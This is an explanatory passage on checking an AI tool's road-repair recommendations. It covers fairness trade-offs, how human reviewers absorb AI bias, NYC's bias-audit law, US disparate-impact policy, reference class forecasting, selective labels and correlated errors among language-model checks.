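In most real cases, it is mathematically impossible for recommendations to treat groups equally on every measure at once. The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high score was about equally likely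 to be correct for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures were right.

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains why with one equation. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group's cases that are truly positive, such as roads that need repair. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of the tool's picks that are correct. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Then:

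FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N roads, pN need repair and the tool correctly picks (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct pick there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong picks by the (1 − p)N roads that don't need repair gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong picks or no correct ones.

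Suppose a tool flags every road it classifies as needing repair, without a limit of 60. Half of the roads in district A and a fifth in district B need repair. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both districts.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Roads that need repair | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
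| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The tool is equally reliable in both districts on two measures. But a sound road in A is four times as likely to get a needless repair as one in B, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

The department could force the false positive rates to match, but the tool would then make more mistakes. Lowering A's rate to 5% with the same PPV would mean missing 40 of the 50 roads in A that need repair. Raising B's rate to 20% with the same FNR would mean flagging 16 sound roads in B along with the 16 it correctly flags, so half of its picks there would be wrong.

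Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result about three conditions for tools that give each case a probability. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance in every group. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out negative. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

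The reviewer, or preferably the department, has to choose which inequality matters most, based on what each error does to people. If the tool misses a dangerous road, someone may be hurt, whereas a needless repair mostly wastes money, so the road department has reason to compare false negative rates first. For a defendant whom a court may detain, a false positive can mean jail, so false positive rates could well come first. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues many more definitions of fairness, each with its own assumptions. With so many available, a department that picks one after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its list satisfies.

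The department can fix some gaps between groups despite the impossibility result. Under-recorded severity in B, for example, raises B's false negative rate, and better inspections would remove that increase. The equation applies to the gap that remains after the department has fixed errors of this kind.

### Whether reviewers remove bias

A reviewer without a batch test must rely on noticing bias while working through cases. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this, even when they have been told about the bias.

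Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Each set of five contained two white and two non-white men with equally good résumés, plus one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to pick three, so anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. For high-status jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI advice. This rose to 90% with a simulated AI that recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% with one that recommended only the non-white candidates.

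The results for milder bias matter more for review. The researchers set the strength of this bias by running real language models on the same task. For high-status jobs, the mildly biased AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of its recommendations, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants' choices differed significantly from the AI's rate only when it recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other, which is the only condition in which a person could see the bias in a single set of résumés. Even then, the difference was only 9 to 15 percentage points.

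Since the four candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and had no reason to object to its recommendations in any single set. A reviewer who sees real differences in quality might resist more. But much of the effect of bias is in close cases, and the road requests near the cut-off are close cases too. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference. Doubts about the AI did not reliably protect against its influence either. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

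Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy in which some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious links between, for example, race and status. Taking the test seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose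 well.

One group of participants decided alone, another had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two kinds equally often. Those without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

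Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality, which had as much influence with AI advice as without it. Reviewers can therefore add their own bias when they override a tool, as well as pass on the tool's bias when they follow it, sometimes in the same batch. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI.

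In the study's loan model, leaving out gender and nationality lowered measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. The researchers had first tried bias-correction software but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once. The model without them still used income, which can act as a proxy for either.

A third experiment often comes up in this debate, though it did not compare how groups of people are treated. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, and a checklist showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out whether the student deserved 8 or 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

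They measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the correct one. When the 5 was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers believed that the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted averages were 1.58 points for an AI's mark and 1.38 for a colleague's, a difference of about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, teachers ended up further from the correct mark with either label than when it was too harsh, and the label made no significant difference.

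The 22% is therefore a gap in accuracy, not a measure of inequality between groups of students. It could lead to inequality if an AI marked mainly one group too harshly, because reviewers would leave more of those errors uncorrected. The road tool's equivalent of a harsh mark is rating a bad road as sound. In January, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a separate trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, to study whether teachers grade identical work differently under different students' names and how AI affects this.

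A city could win residents' trust by adding a human reviewer, even one who catches no disparities. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They considered an algorithm's decision less fair than a human judge's, but this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

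### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City is one of the few places that require employers to run batch tests. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and divides each by the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

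The law also has a large gap where people review the output, and GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* points to exemptions when humans remain involved. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the output as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Yet those recruiters may reproduce the tool's bias almost exactly, as participants in the University of Washington experiment did.

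Reviews of enforcement have found little compliance. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The low count is hard to interpret because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool or has judged itself exempt.

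In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of its audit law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An audit law evidently needs an enforcer who can recognise a missing audit. Even with full compliance, the public would learn the tool's selection rates but not whom the employer hired.

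### Where US rules stand in late 2026

The four-fifths rule belongs to a legal doctrine called disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if the employer didn't intend to. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, in 1991. In a claim, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

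The Trump administration has been withdrawing federal support for this doctrine. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, the law reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office accepts that statistics can still be part of the evidence for intent.

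The opinion changes what federal agencies do more than what the law requires. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Private plaintiffs can still sue, according to a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion "isn't a free pass" to stop monitoring selection tools statistically. But Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

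The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had appeared by early December. The rescission would not bind other agencies, though the federal government's personnel office has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

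The data for such tests are also shrinking. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers. On December 8 it voted 2–1 to end the annual report by large companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that investigators can still subpoena such data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, warned that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. Employers can still run their own batch tests, but outsiders will have less data to compare the results with.

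These employment rules do not govern road repairs. A city that receives federal money is subject to Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations on the ground that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. A works department therefore faces less federal pressure to look for unintended disparities, but it may still want to know whether it is neglecting a district.

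The reviewer's response to a gap can itself create a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven's fire department discarded a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a strong basis for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In the road department, moving three repairs from A to B would give A 33 and B 27 and raise the ratio to 0.82. If the districts differ by race and the reviewer moves the repairs to even out the results by race, the city could face a claim of intentional discrimination. The swap would also leave the errors in B's severity records uncorrected. A better override is to send the list back, have engineers inspect roads in both districts by the same standard, and rerun the tool on all 200 requests with the corrected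 records.

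## Comparing a recommendation with past projects

An AI can treat every district alike in its list of recommended repairs and still forecast costs that are far too low. To check for this, a reviewer can find completed repairs similar to each recommended one, look up their forecast and final costs, and see where the AI's forecast falls within the range of those figures.

Suppose the tool forecasts $1.0 million for Mill Street, including the drain and the retaining wall. The department has records of 20 completed repairs of similar size, and only two cost less than $1.0 million in today's prices. The forecast may still be right, but the reviewer can now ask the engineers why Mill Street should cost less than 18 of the 20 similar repairs.

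Two other uses of old records are easy to confuse with this check. Backtesting means running the AI on old cases and comparing its answers with the known outcomes. It measures how well the tool does in general, though it overstates the performance of a tool that learned from those same cases, and it can't show that the forecast for Mill Street is unusual. Looking up one similar case is quicker, but a single case doesn't show the range of past costs. If Canal Street cost $1.1 million last year but was the third cheapest of the 20, it supports the forecast much less than it appears to.

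### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information forecasters can use. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as the state of Mill Street's drain. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, so they underestimate how long projects take and what they cost. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and it often occurs even when forecasters are penalized for underestimating.

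The arithmetic behind merge bias is part of the explanation. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds, but a planner who considers these mishaps one at a time will dismiss each as unlikely. Adding a margin for delay rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate. The remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take, instead of listing possible causes of delay. Kahneman and Tversky called this an "external approach", and later writers call it the outside view.

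Their procedure has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an estimate from the details of the case, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. It is 1 if estimates predict outcomes perfectly and 0 if they are useless. If it is 0, the best forecast is the average. If similar repairs cost $1.5 million on average and ρ is 0.6, the corrected figure for Mill Street is 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.0 − 1.5), or $1.2 million.

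The same correlation limits how precise a forecast can be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. A fairly good forecaster, with a ρ of 0.6, can therefore narrow the range by only a fifth. If nine in ten similar repairs cost between $0.9 million and $2.1 million, and the tool gives Mill Street a 90% range of $0.95 million to $1.05 million, the reviewer has strong grounds to think the tool's range is too narrow. People also give ranges that are too narrow. When they were 98% sure of a range, the true value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time.

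Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and they designed it for people's intuitive forecasts, which tend to be too extreme. A statistical model fitted to minimise its squared errors already pulls its forecasts towards the average, so correcting it again would move the Mill Street forecast too far. The department can check whether the tool needs the correction by comparing its earlier forecasts with actual costs. If repairs that the tool forecast at $500,000 below average did cost about $500,000 less than average, its forecasts don't need the correction.

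### From past overruns to an uplift

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a routine for public works called reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005, as Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recounts. The routine replaces the judgement about correlation with a calculation from past overruns:

1. Choose a class of completed, similar projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30.
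2. Divide each project's actual cost by its forecast cost, and sort the ratios.
3. Decide what risk of overrun is acceptable, and read off the uplift, the percentage to add to the new forecast.

Suppose the ratios of actual to forecast cost for the department's 20 repairs are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 1.05, 1.07, 1.10, 1.12, 1.15, 1.18, 1.21, 1.25, 1.29, 1.34, 1.40, 1.48, 1.60, 1.75 and 2.10. If the department accepts a 20% risk of overrun, it needs the 80th percentile, the ratio that 80% of the repairs did not exceed. That is the 16th value, 1.40, so a forecast of $1.0 million becomes a budget of $1.4 million. If it accepts a 50% risk, it would use the median, about 1.17, and budget $1.17 million. For rail projects, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an uplift of 40% at a 50% risk of overrun and 68% at a 10% risk.

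The figure of 1.40 is uncertain because it is estimated from only 20 past repairs. Each repair had an 80% chance of falling below the true 80th percentile, the one the department would find if it had unlimited similar repairs to study. The 13th value is too high only if 12 or fewer of the 20 repairs fell below the true percentile, which has about a 3% chance. The 20th value is too low only if all 20 did, which has a chance of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The interval from the 13th value to the 20th therefore covers the true 80th percentile about 96% of the time. In this example it runs from 1.25 to 2.10, so the right budget could be anywhere from $1.25 million to $2.1 million. With 100 past repairs, the interval from the 72nd value to the 88th would cover the true percentile about as often.

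Small classes are even worse for estimating rare, expensive failures. There is a 12% chance that all 20 repairs fell below the true 90th percentile. If they did, a department that wants only a 10% risk of exceeding its budget would need an uplift larger than the worst overrun on record.

The reviewer also shouldn't apply 1.40 to each of the 60 repairs and add up the results. As in a Monte Carlo simulation, the uplift needed on the total depends on how strongly the overruns are correlated. If they are independent and the repairs are about the same size, an uplift of about 28% on the total gives the same 80% assurance. If a single cause drives all the overruns, the total needs the full 40%.

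### Official use in Britain

The UK government made reference class forecasting compulsory for large projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells appraisers to adjust their estimates of cost, benefits and duration explicitly, using data from past or similar projects. The text of the guidance, *Optimism bias*, says that departments without such data should start collecting it and use the best available data in the meantime. The Treasury's generic percentages are a fallback. For example, an earlier Green Book added between 2% and 24% to the capital cost of standard buildings, according to an LSE blog post. The government shortened and restructured the Green Book in February 2026, and the new edition, *The Green Book 2026*, still has a section on optimism bias.

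More detailed figures are available for transport. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) sets an uplift for roads of 46% at the first outline of a scheme, 23% at the next stage and 20% at the full business case. The department has since issued a newer version of *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs*, which anyone applying the uplifts should check first. Because the uplift falls as a scheme develops, a reviewer must use records of forecasts made at the same stage. Ratios from detailed designs would give too small an uplift for a forecast that an AI tool makes from a resident's request and a photograph.

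The Department for Transport uses these uplifts to test whether a scheme would still be worth its cost if past overruns happened again. It prefers to base contingency budgets on a project's own risk assessment. It helps to keep the two figures separate because managers with a generous budget are more likely to spend it. The road department could approve Mill Street on the assumption that it may cost $1.4 million, but give the crew $1.17 million and hold the rest centrally.

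### Whether the method improves forecasts

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the largest test of real use. It covers 39 British transport projects that were approved after the 2003 rule, completed before 2019 and cost over $100 million each. Their costs exceeded the forecasts by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 large public projects. But the earlier projects were not all in transport, and Park could not obtain their records, so some of the improvement may come from comparing different kinds of project.

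Park's second comparison was with 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. The British projects had budgets meant to give them a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did, although one overran by 176%. The American budgets were meant to give a 70% chance, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. The British result could be luck, since projects with exactly a 50% chance of success would do at least that well about 10% of the time. An American shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the simulations were overconfident than that the British uplifts beat their target. Other differences between the two countries could also explain the gap in results.

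Most other tests apply the method to finished projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before design, but simple regression did better once detailed estimates existed. A test on construction work used four classes of projects, from all construction down to office finishing. The method beat Monte Carlo simulation only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method, because existing forecasts were good. In a multi-billion-kroner Danish project followed over several years, the method did not improve the estimates.

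More accurate cost estimates don't guarantee better choices either. One study that Cantarelli and colleagues describe applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Higher cost estimates would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and overall the method did not improve the portfolio's economic performance. Similarly, a reviewer who adds 40% to every forecast and then rejects whatever looks too expensive would avoid some overruns but also reject some good recommendations.

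### When the forecaster is an AI

An uplift corrects for the errors of whoever made the past forecasts. If the department's engineers made all 20, the uplift of 1.40 measures their errors, and the reviewer has no reason to expect the tool's errors to be the same. The reviewer therefore has to find out what data the tool uses before applying the uplift. If the tool was trained on final costs, a $1.4 million forecast for a street would already include the usual overrun, and applying the uplift would count the overrun twice, raising the forecast to $1.96 million. If the tool was trained on the engineers' estimates, or takes one as an input, its forecast may also be too low and need most of the uplift.

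Human forecasters already differ widely in accuracy. Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically overran by 2.7%, and *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) reports that development banks' estimates were accurate. A 40% uplift would badly overcorrect both sets of estimates.

The same language model can make different predictions depending on whether it is given past cases. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) tested how well three models predicted the run times of computing jobs. On one set of 41 jobs, every prediction made without past cases was too low. The table shows each model's average error and how it changed when the model was given five past jobs with their run times.

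| Model | No past cases | Five past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 67% too low | 16% too low |
| GPT-OSS | 90% too low | 15% too high |
| Qwen | 79% too low | 167% too high |

An uplift learned from Qwen's first set of predictions would have made its second set far worse. Computing jobs that last about a second are very different from road repairs, so these percentages won't apply to road repairs. But the result suggests that a department needs a new record whenever it changes the model or its inputs.

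The two best statistical models trained on past jobs, both built from decision trees, did much better than the language models. They were off by an average of 7% to 8% in either direction, while simpler regression models were off by about 22%. Predictions that used the median run time of past jobs, regardless of the new job's size, were off by 135% on average. A search for the closest past job found no usable match for any of the 41 jobs. Past jobs were therefore useful only to methods that could adjust for differences between jobs.

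Research on construction and engineering projects suggests the same. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of offshore oil and gas projects in which machine learning trained on reference-class data forecast better than the reference class alone. In another study, which used simulated decisions, a forecast that combined a model with a reference class had a lower error than either alone. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) proposes graph neural networks, which represent a project as linked activities, so that slow work by one crew affects the forecast for every activity that depends on it. If the road department buys a tool like this, the tool will already contain much of what a reference class could add, so the reviewer's comparison will find fewer errors.

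Until the tool has a record of its own, the reviewer can compare its forecasts with the cost per square metre of past repairs, since that figure doesn't depend on who made the forecasts. The department can also have the tool forecast repairs that are under way and store the forecasts before the final bills arrive. The AI IQ Blog recommends tracking predictions against outcomes to judge an AI tool. After 20 or 30 completed repairs, doing so would give the department the ratios for the tool's own uplift.

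### Projects without peers, and changed conditions

Some projects have no obvious peers. If Mill Street is to be the city's first road with heating pipes under the surface, no past repair matches it. For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of unlike projects are hard to compare, but their percentage overruns are easier to compare because they all depend on how realistic the planning was. The department could use overruns on its other first attempts, such as its first porous pavement and its first solar-powered crossing. Designers of fusion power plants have similarly proposed comparing their plants with equally new and complex projects from other fields.

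*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that unfamiliar projects gain the most from the outside view, even though their reference class is harder to choose. That is plausible where bias is concerned, because planners have the least experience with such projects to restrain their optimism. But a class of dissimilar projects produces a wide range of outcomes, and a reviewer should consider the whole range instead of quoting only the middle. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. The department needs a stress test or a pilot for those.

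Changed prices are easier to handle, because the reviewer can convert old costs to today's prices with a construction price index. The Department for Transport assumes that construction costs rise 2.1% a year faster than prices in general, so a reviewer who corrected a five-year-old bill only for general inflation would understate it by about 10%. Price changes have less effect on ratios of actual to forecast cost, as long as both figures are in the same year's prices.

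New rules can make old records misleading, and no index corrects for this. Suppose the state now requires crews to test old asphalt for coal tar and to treat contaminated material as hazardous waste. Records of repairs from before the rule don't include that cost. The department can drop those repairs, which leaves a smaller class and a less certain uplift, or keep them and add an engineer's estimate of the new cost. Adding an estimate brings back some of the inside view, and the reviewer should record the estimate as an assumption.

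### Missing records and cancelled projects

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* says the hardest part of the method is finding good projects with valid data. Dacre (2024) writes in *Is AI All Smoke and Mirrors, or Will It Transform Our Profession?* that many organisations have no systematic process for collecting and storing project data, and many find their data scattered across systems with inconsistent definitions. For example, one office may include design fees in the cost of a repair while another leaves them out. Even good records can disappear. Park had no British records from before 2003 because the government keeps them for only six years after the last entry.

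Missing projects distort the comparison most when the reason they are missing is related to how they turned out. Park's data omit cancelled projects, which include many of the worst. Suppose the road department began 25 repairs and abandoned five when their costs got out of hand, so that its records of completed work hold the 20 ratios listed earlier. The 80th percentile of all 25 is the 20th value, which is 2.10 if the five would have overrun by more than any of the others and 1.34 if they would have overrun by less. The reviewer can't tell where the true figure falls in that range without knowing more about the abandoned repairs, but the calculation takes two minutes and shows whether the missing projects matter. Here they clearly do, so someone should look up what the department had spent on the five when it abandoned them and what it then expected the rest of the work to cost.

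### Choosing the class to fit the answer

Nearly every project belongs to several classes. For a forecast of a book's sales, Kahneman and Tversky considered books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. A broad class gives a better estimate of the spread of outcomes but may include cases too unlike the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects that found this trade-off. As the researchers matched projects on more properties, accuracy rose, but the classes shrank and the results became less dependable.

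This lets anyone who wants a particular answer look for it. Suppose the five worst overruns among the 20 repairs all happened in the rainy season. A reviewer who restricts the class to dry-season work has 15 repairs left, with an 80th percentile of 1.21 instead of 1.40, and Mill Street's budget falls from $1.4 million to $1.21 million. The restriction is reasonable if the crew will work in the dry season, but not if the reviewer thought of the weather only after seeing the 1.40.

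Adjusting the uplift afterwards has the same weakness. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that the method assumes a project will do no better or worse than its class, and warns that adjustments can bring the original bias back unless strong evidence supports them. People can also manipulate the forecast before the uplift is added. A district engineer who knows that the department adds 40% can submit $714,000 for a $1.0 million repair and still have about $1.0 million approved.

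Flyvbjerg has argued that the method has little potential where politics is the main reason for bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park that it can also reduce deliberate bias if an independent body does the checking. The two positions are compatible if the project's promoters don't control the choice of class. In Britain, promoters submit evidence for an uplift, but the Department for Transport decides which one to use. The road department can have its finance office fix the class before the tool produces a forecast, and report the uplifts from one broader and one narrower class as well. Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of similarity for selecting past projects. These make the choice repeatable, but someone still has to decide which features to include.

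### Outcomes known only for the chosen projects

Even complete and accurate records cover only what the department did, so it knows the final cost for the roads it repaired but not for the others. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, so the labelled cases aren't a fair sample of all cases.

The way projects are selected can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose each of the 200 repairs would cost $100,000, and the tool forecasts $80,000 for half of them and $120,000 for the other half, so its forecasts are right on average. If the department prefers cheap repairs and picks 60 from the $80,000 group, actual costs in the records are 1.25 times the forecasts. That ratio is correct for the next list if it is chosen in the same way, but it would raise a $120,000 forecast to $150,000, which is 50%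 too high. An uplift based on completed repairs can therefore suit the 60 recommended roads but mislead a reviewer who uses it to compare them with the other 140.

Antler and Bachi (2026) show in *Naive calibration* that this error can reinforce itself. In their simplest model, an entrepreneur sees an estimate of each project's revenue, which lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is exactly right with probability p and otherwise random, so it is correct on average across all projects. The entrepreneur subtracts the average amount by which past projects fell short of their estimates, and goes ahead if the result covers the cost, c. The records include only projects that went ahead, which had high estimates. Some of those estimates were high by luck, so the records show a shortfall. Subtracting this shortfall restricts new projects to those with even higher estimates, so the shortfall grows until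 it settles at c × (1 − p) / (1 + p).

With c at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the shortfall in the records rises from 0.10 to 0.125 and finally to about 0.13. The entrepreneur ends up demanding an estimate of at least 0.53, while someone who knew how the estimates worked would accept anything above 0.30. The entrepreneur never discovers the mistake, because rejected projects leave no results. The model assumes that people subtract a fixed amount from every estimate, whereas an uplift adds a percentage. But Antler and Bachi show that their main results also hold for corrections that multiply the estimate. Calculating a separate correction for each level of estimate would avoid the error, if the records held enough cases at each level.

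The department has to obtain outcomes for requests it would normally turn down, because more data of the same kind won't help. It could get firm quotes from contractors for ten of the 140, chosen at random. It could also reserve three of the 60 places for a draw among requests near the cut-off, and record what those repairs cost. Engineers can inspect some of the unrepaired roads after the winter to see how many got worse, which tests the tool's choice of roads as well as its forecasts. A draw is harder to defend when the rejected cases are dangerous, so the department should leave out any road that an engineer considers urgent. The results then apply only to the requests in the draw.

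## When the checks lower the error rate

Each of the three checks misses some wrong recommendations, so a department might run all of them so that one catches what another misses. This works better the less often the checks miss the same cases. Suppose each check misses 30% of wrong recommendations, and a warning from any one of them is enough to stop the action. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of wrong recommendations. If the checks always miss the same cases, running all three still misses 30%, the same as running one.

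A fairly small weakness shared by all the checks is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose a fifth of the wrong recommendations come from a gap in the city's records that none of the checks can reveal, and each check independently misses 12.5% of the others. Each check alone then misses 30% of the wrong recommendations (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), and the three together miss about 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³). A fourth check based on the same records could not bring that below 20%.

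Adding independent checks also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound recommendations, three together will flag 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), and the reviewer has to work out that nothing is wrong.

### How checks come to share errors

The usual cause is shared records. Suppose another city office pays for traffic diversions, so the works department's accounts leave them out. A tool trained on those accounts underestimates the cost of work on Mill Street. The simulator's cost ranges and the reference class of past repairs draw on the same accounts, so the reviewer sees three figures that agree but are all too low. The disparity test can't help, because it doesn't examine costs. For many wrong recommendations, only one or two checks could catch the error, so 2.7% would be optimistic even if every check had its own data.

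A department can create the same problem by using one language model for both the recommendation and the checks. If the model misreads "drain not inspected" as "drain sound", it may recommend a cheap resurfacing, omit the drain from the simulator scenarios it writes, and compare the project with past repairs that included no drain work.

Using another company's model for the checks helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.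 On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

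effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11.

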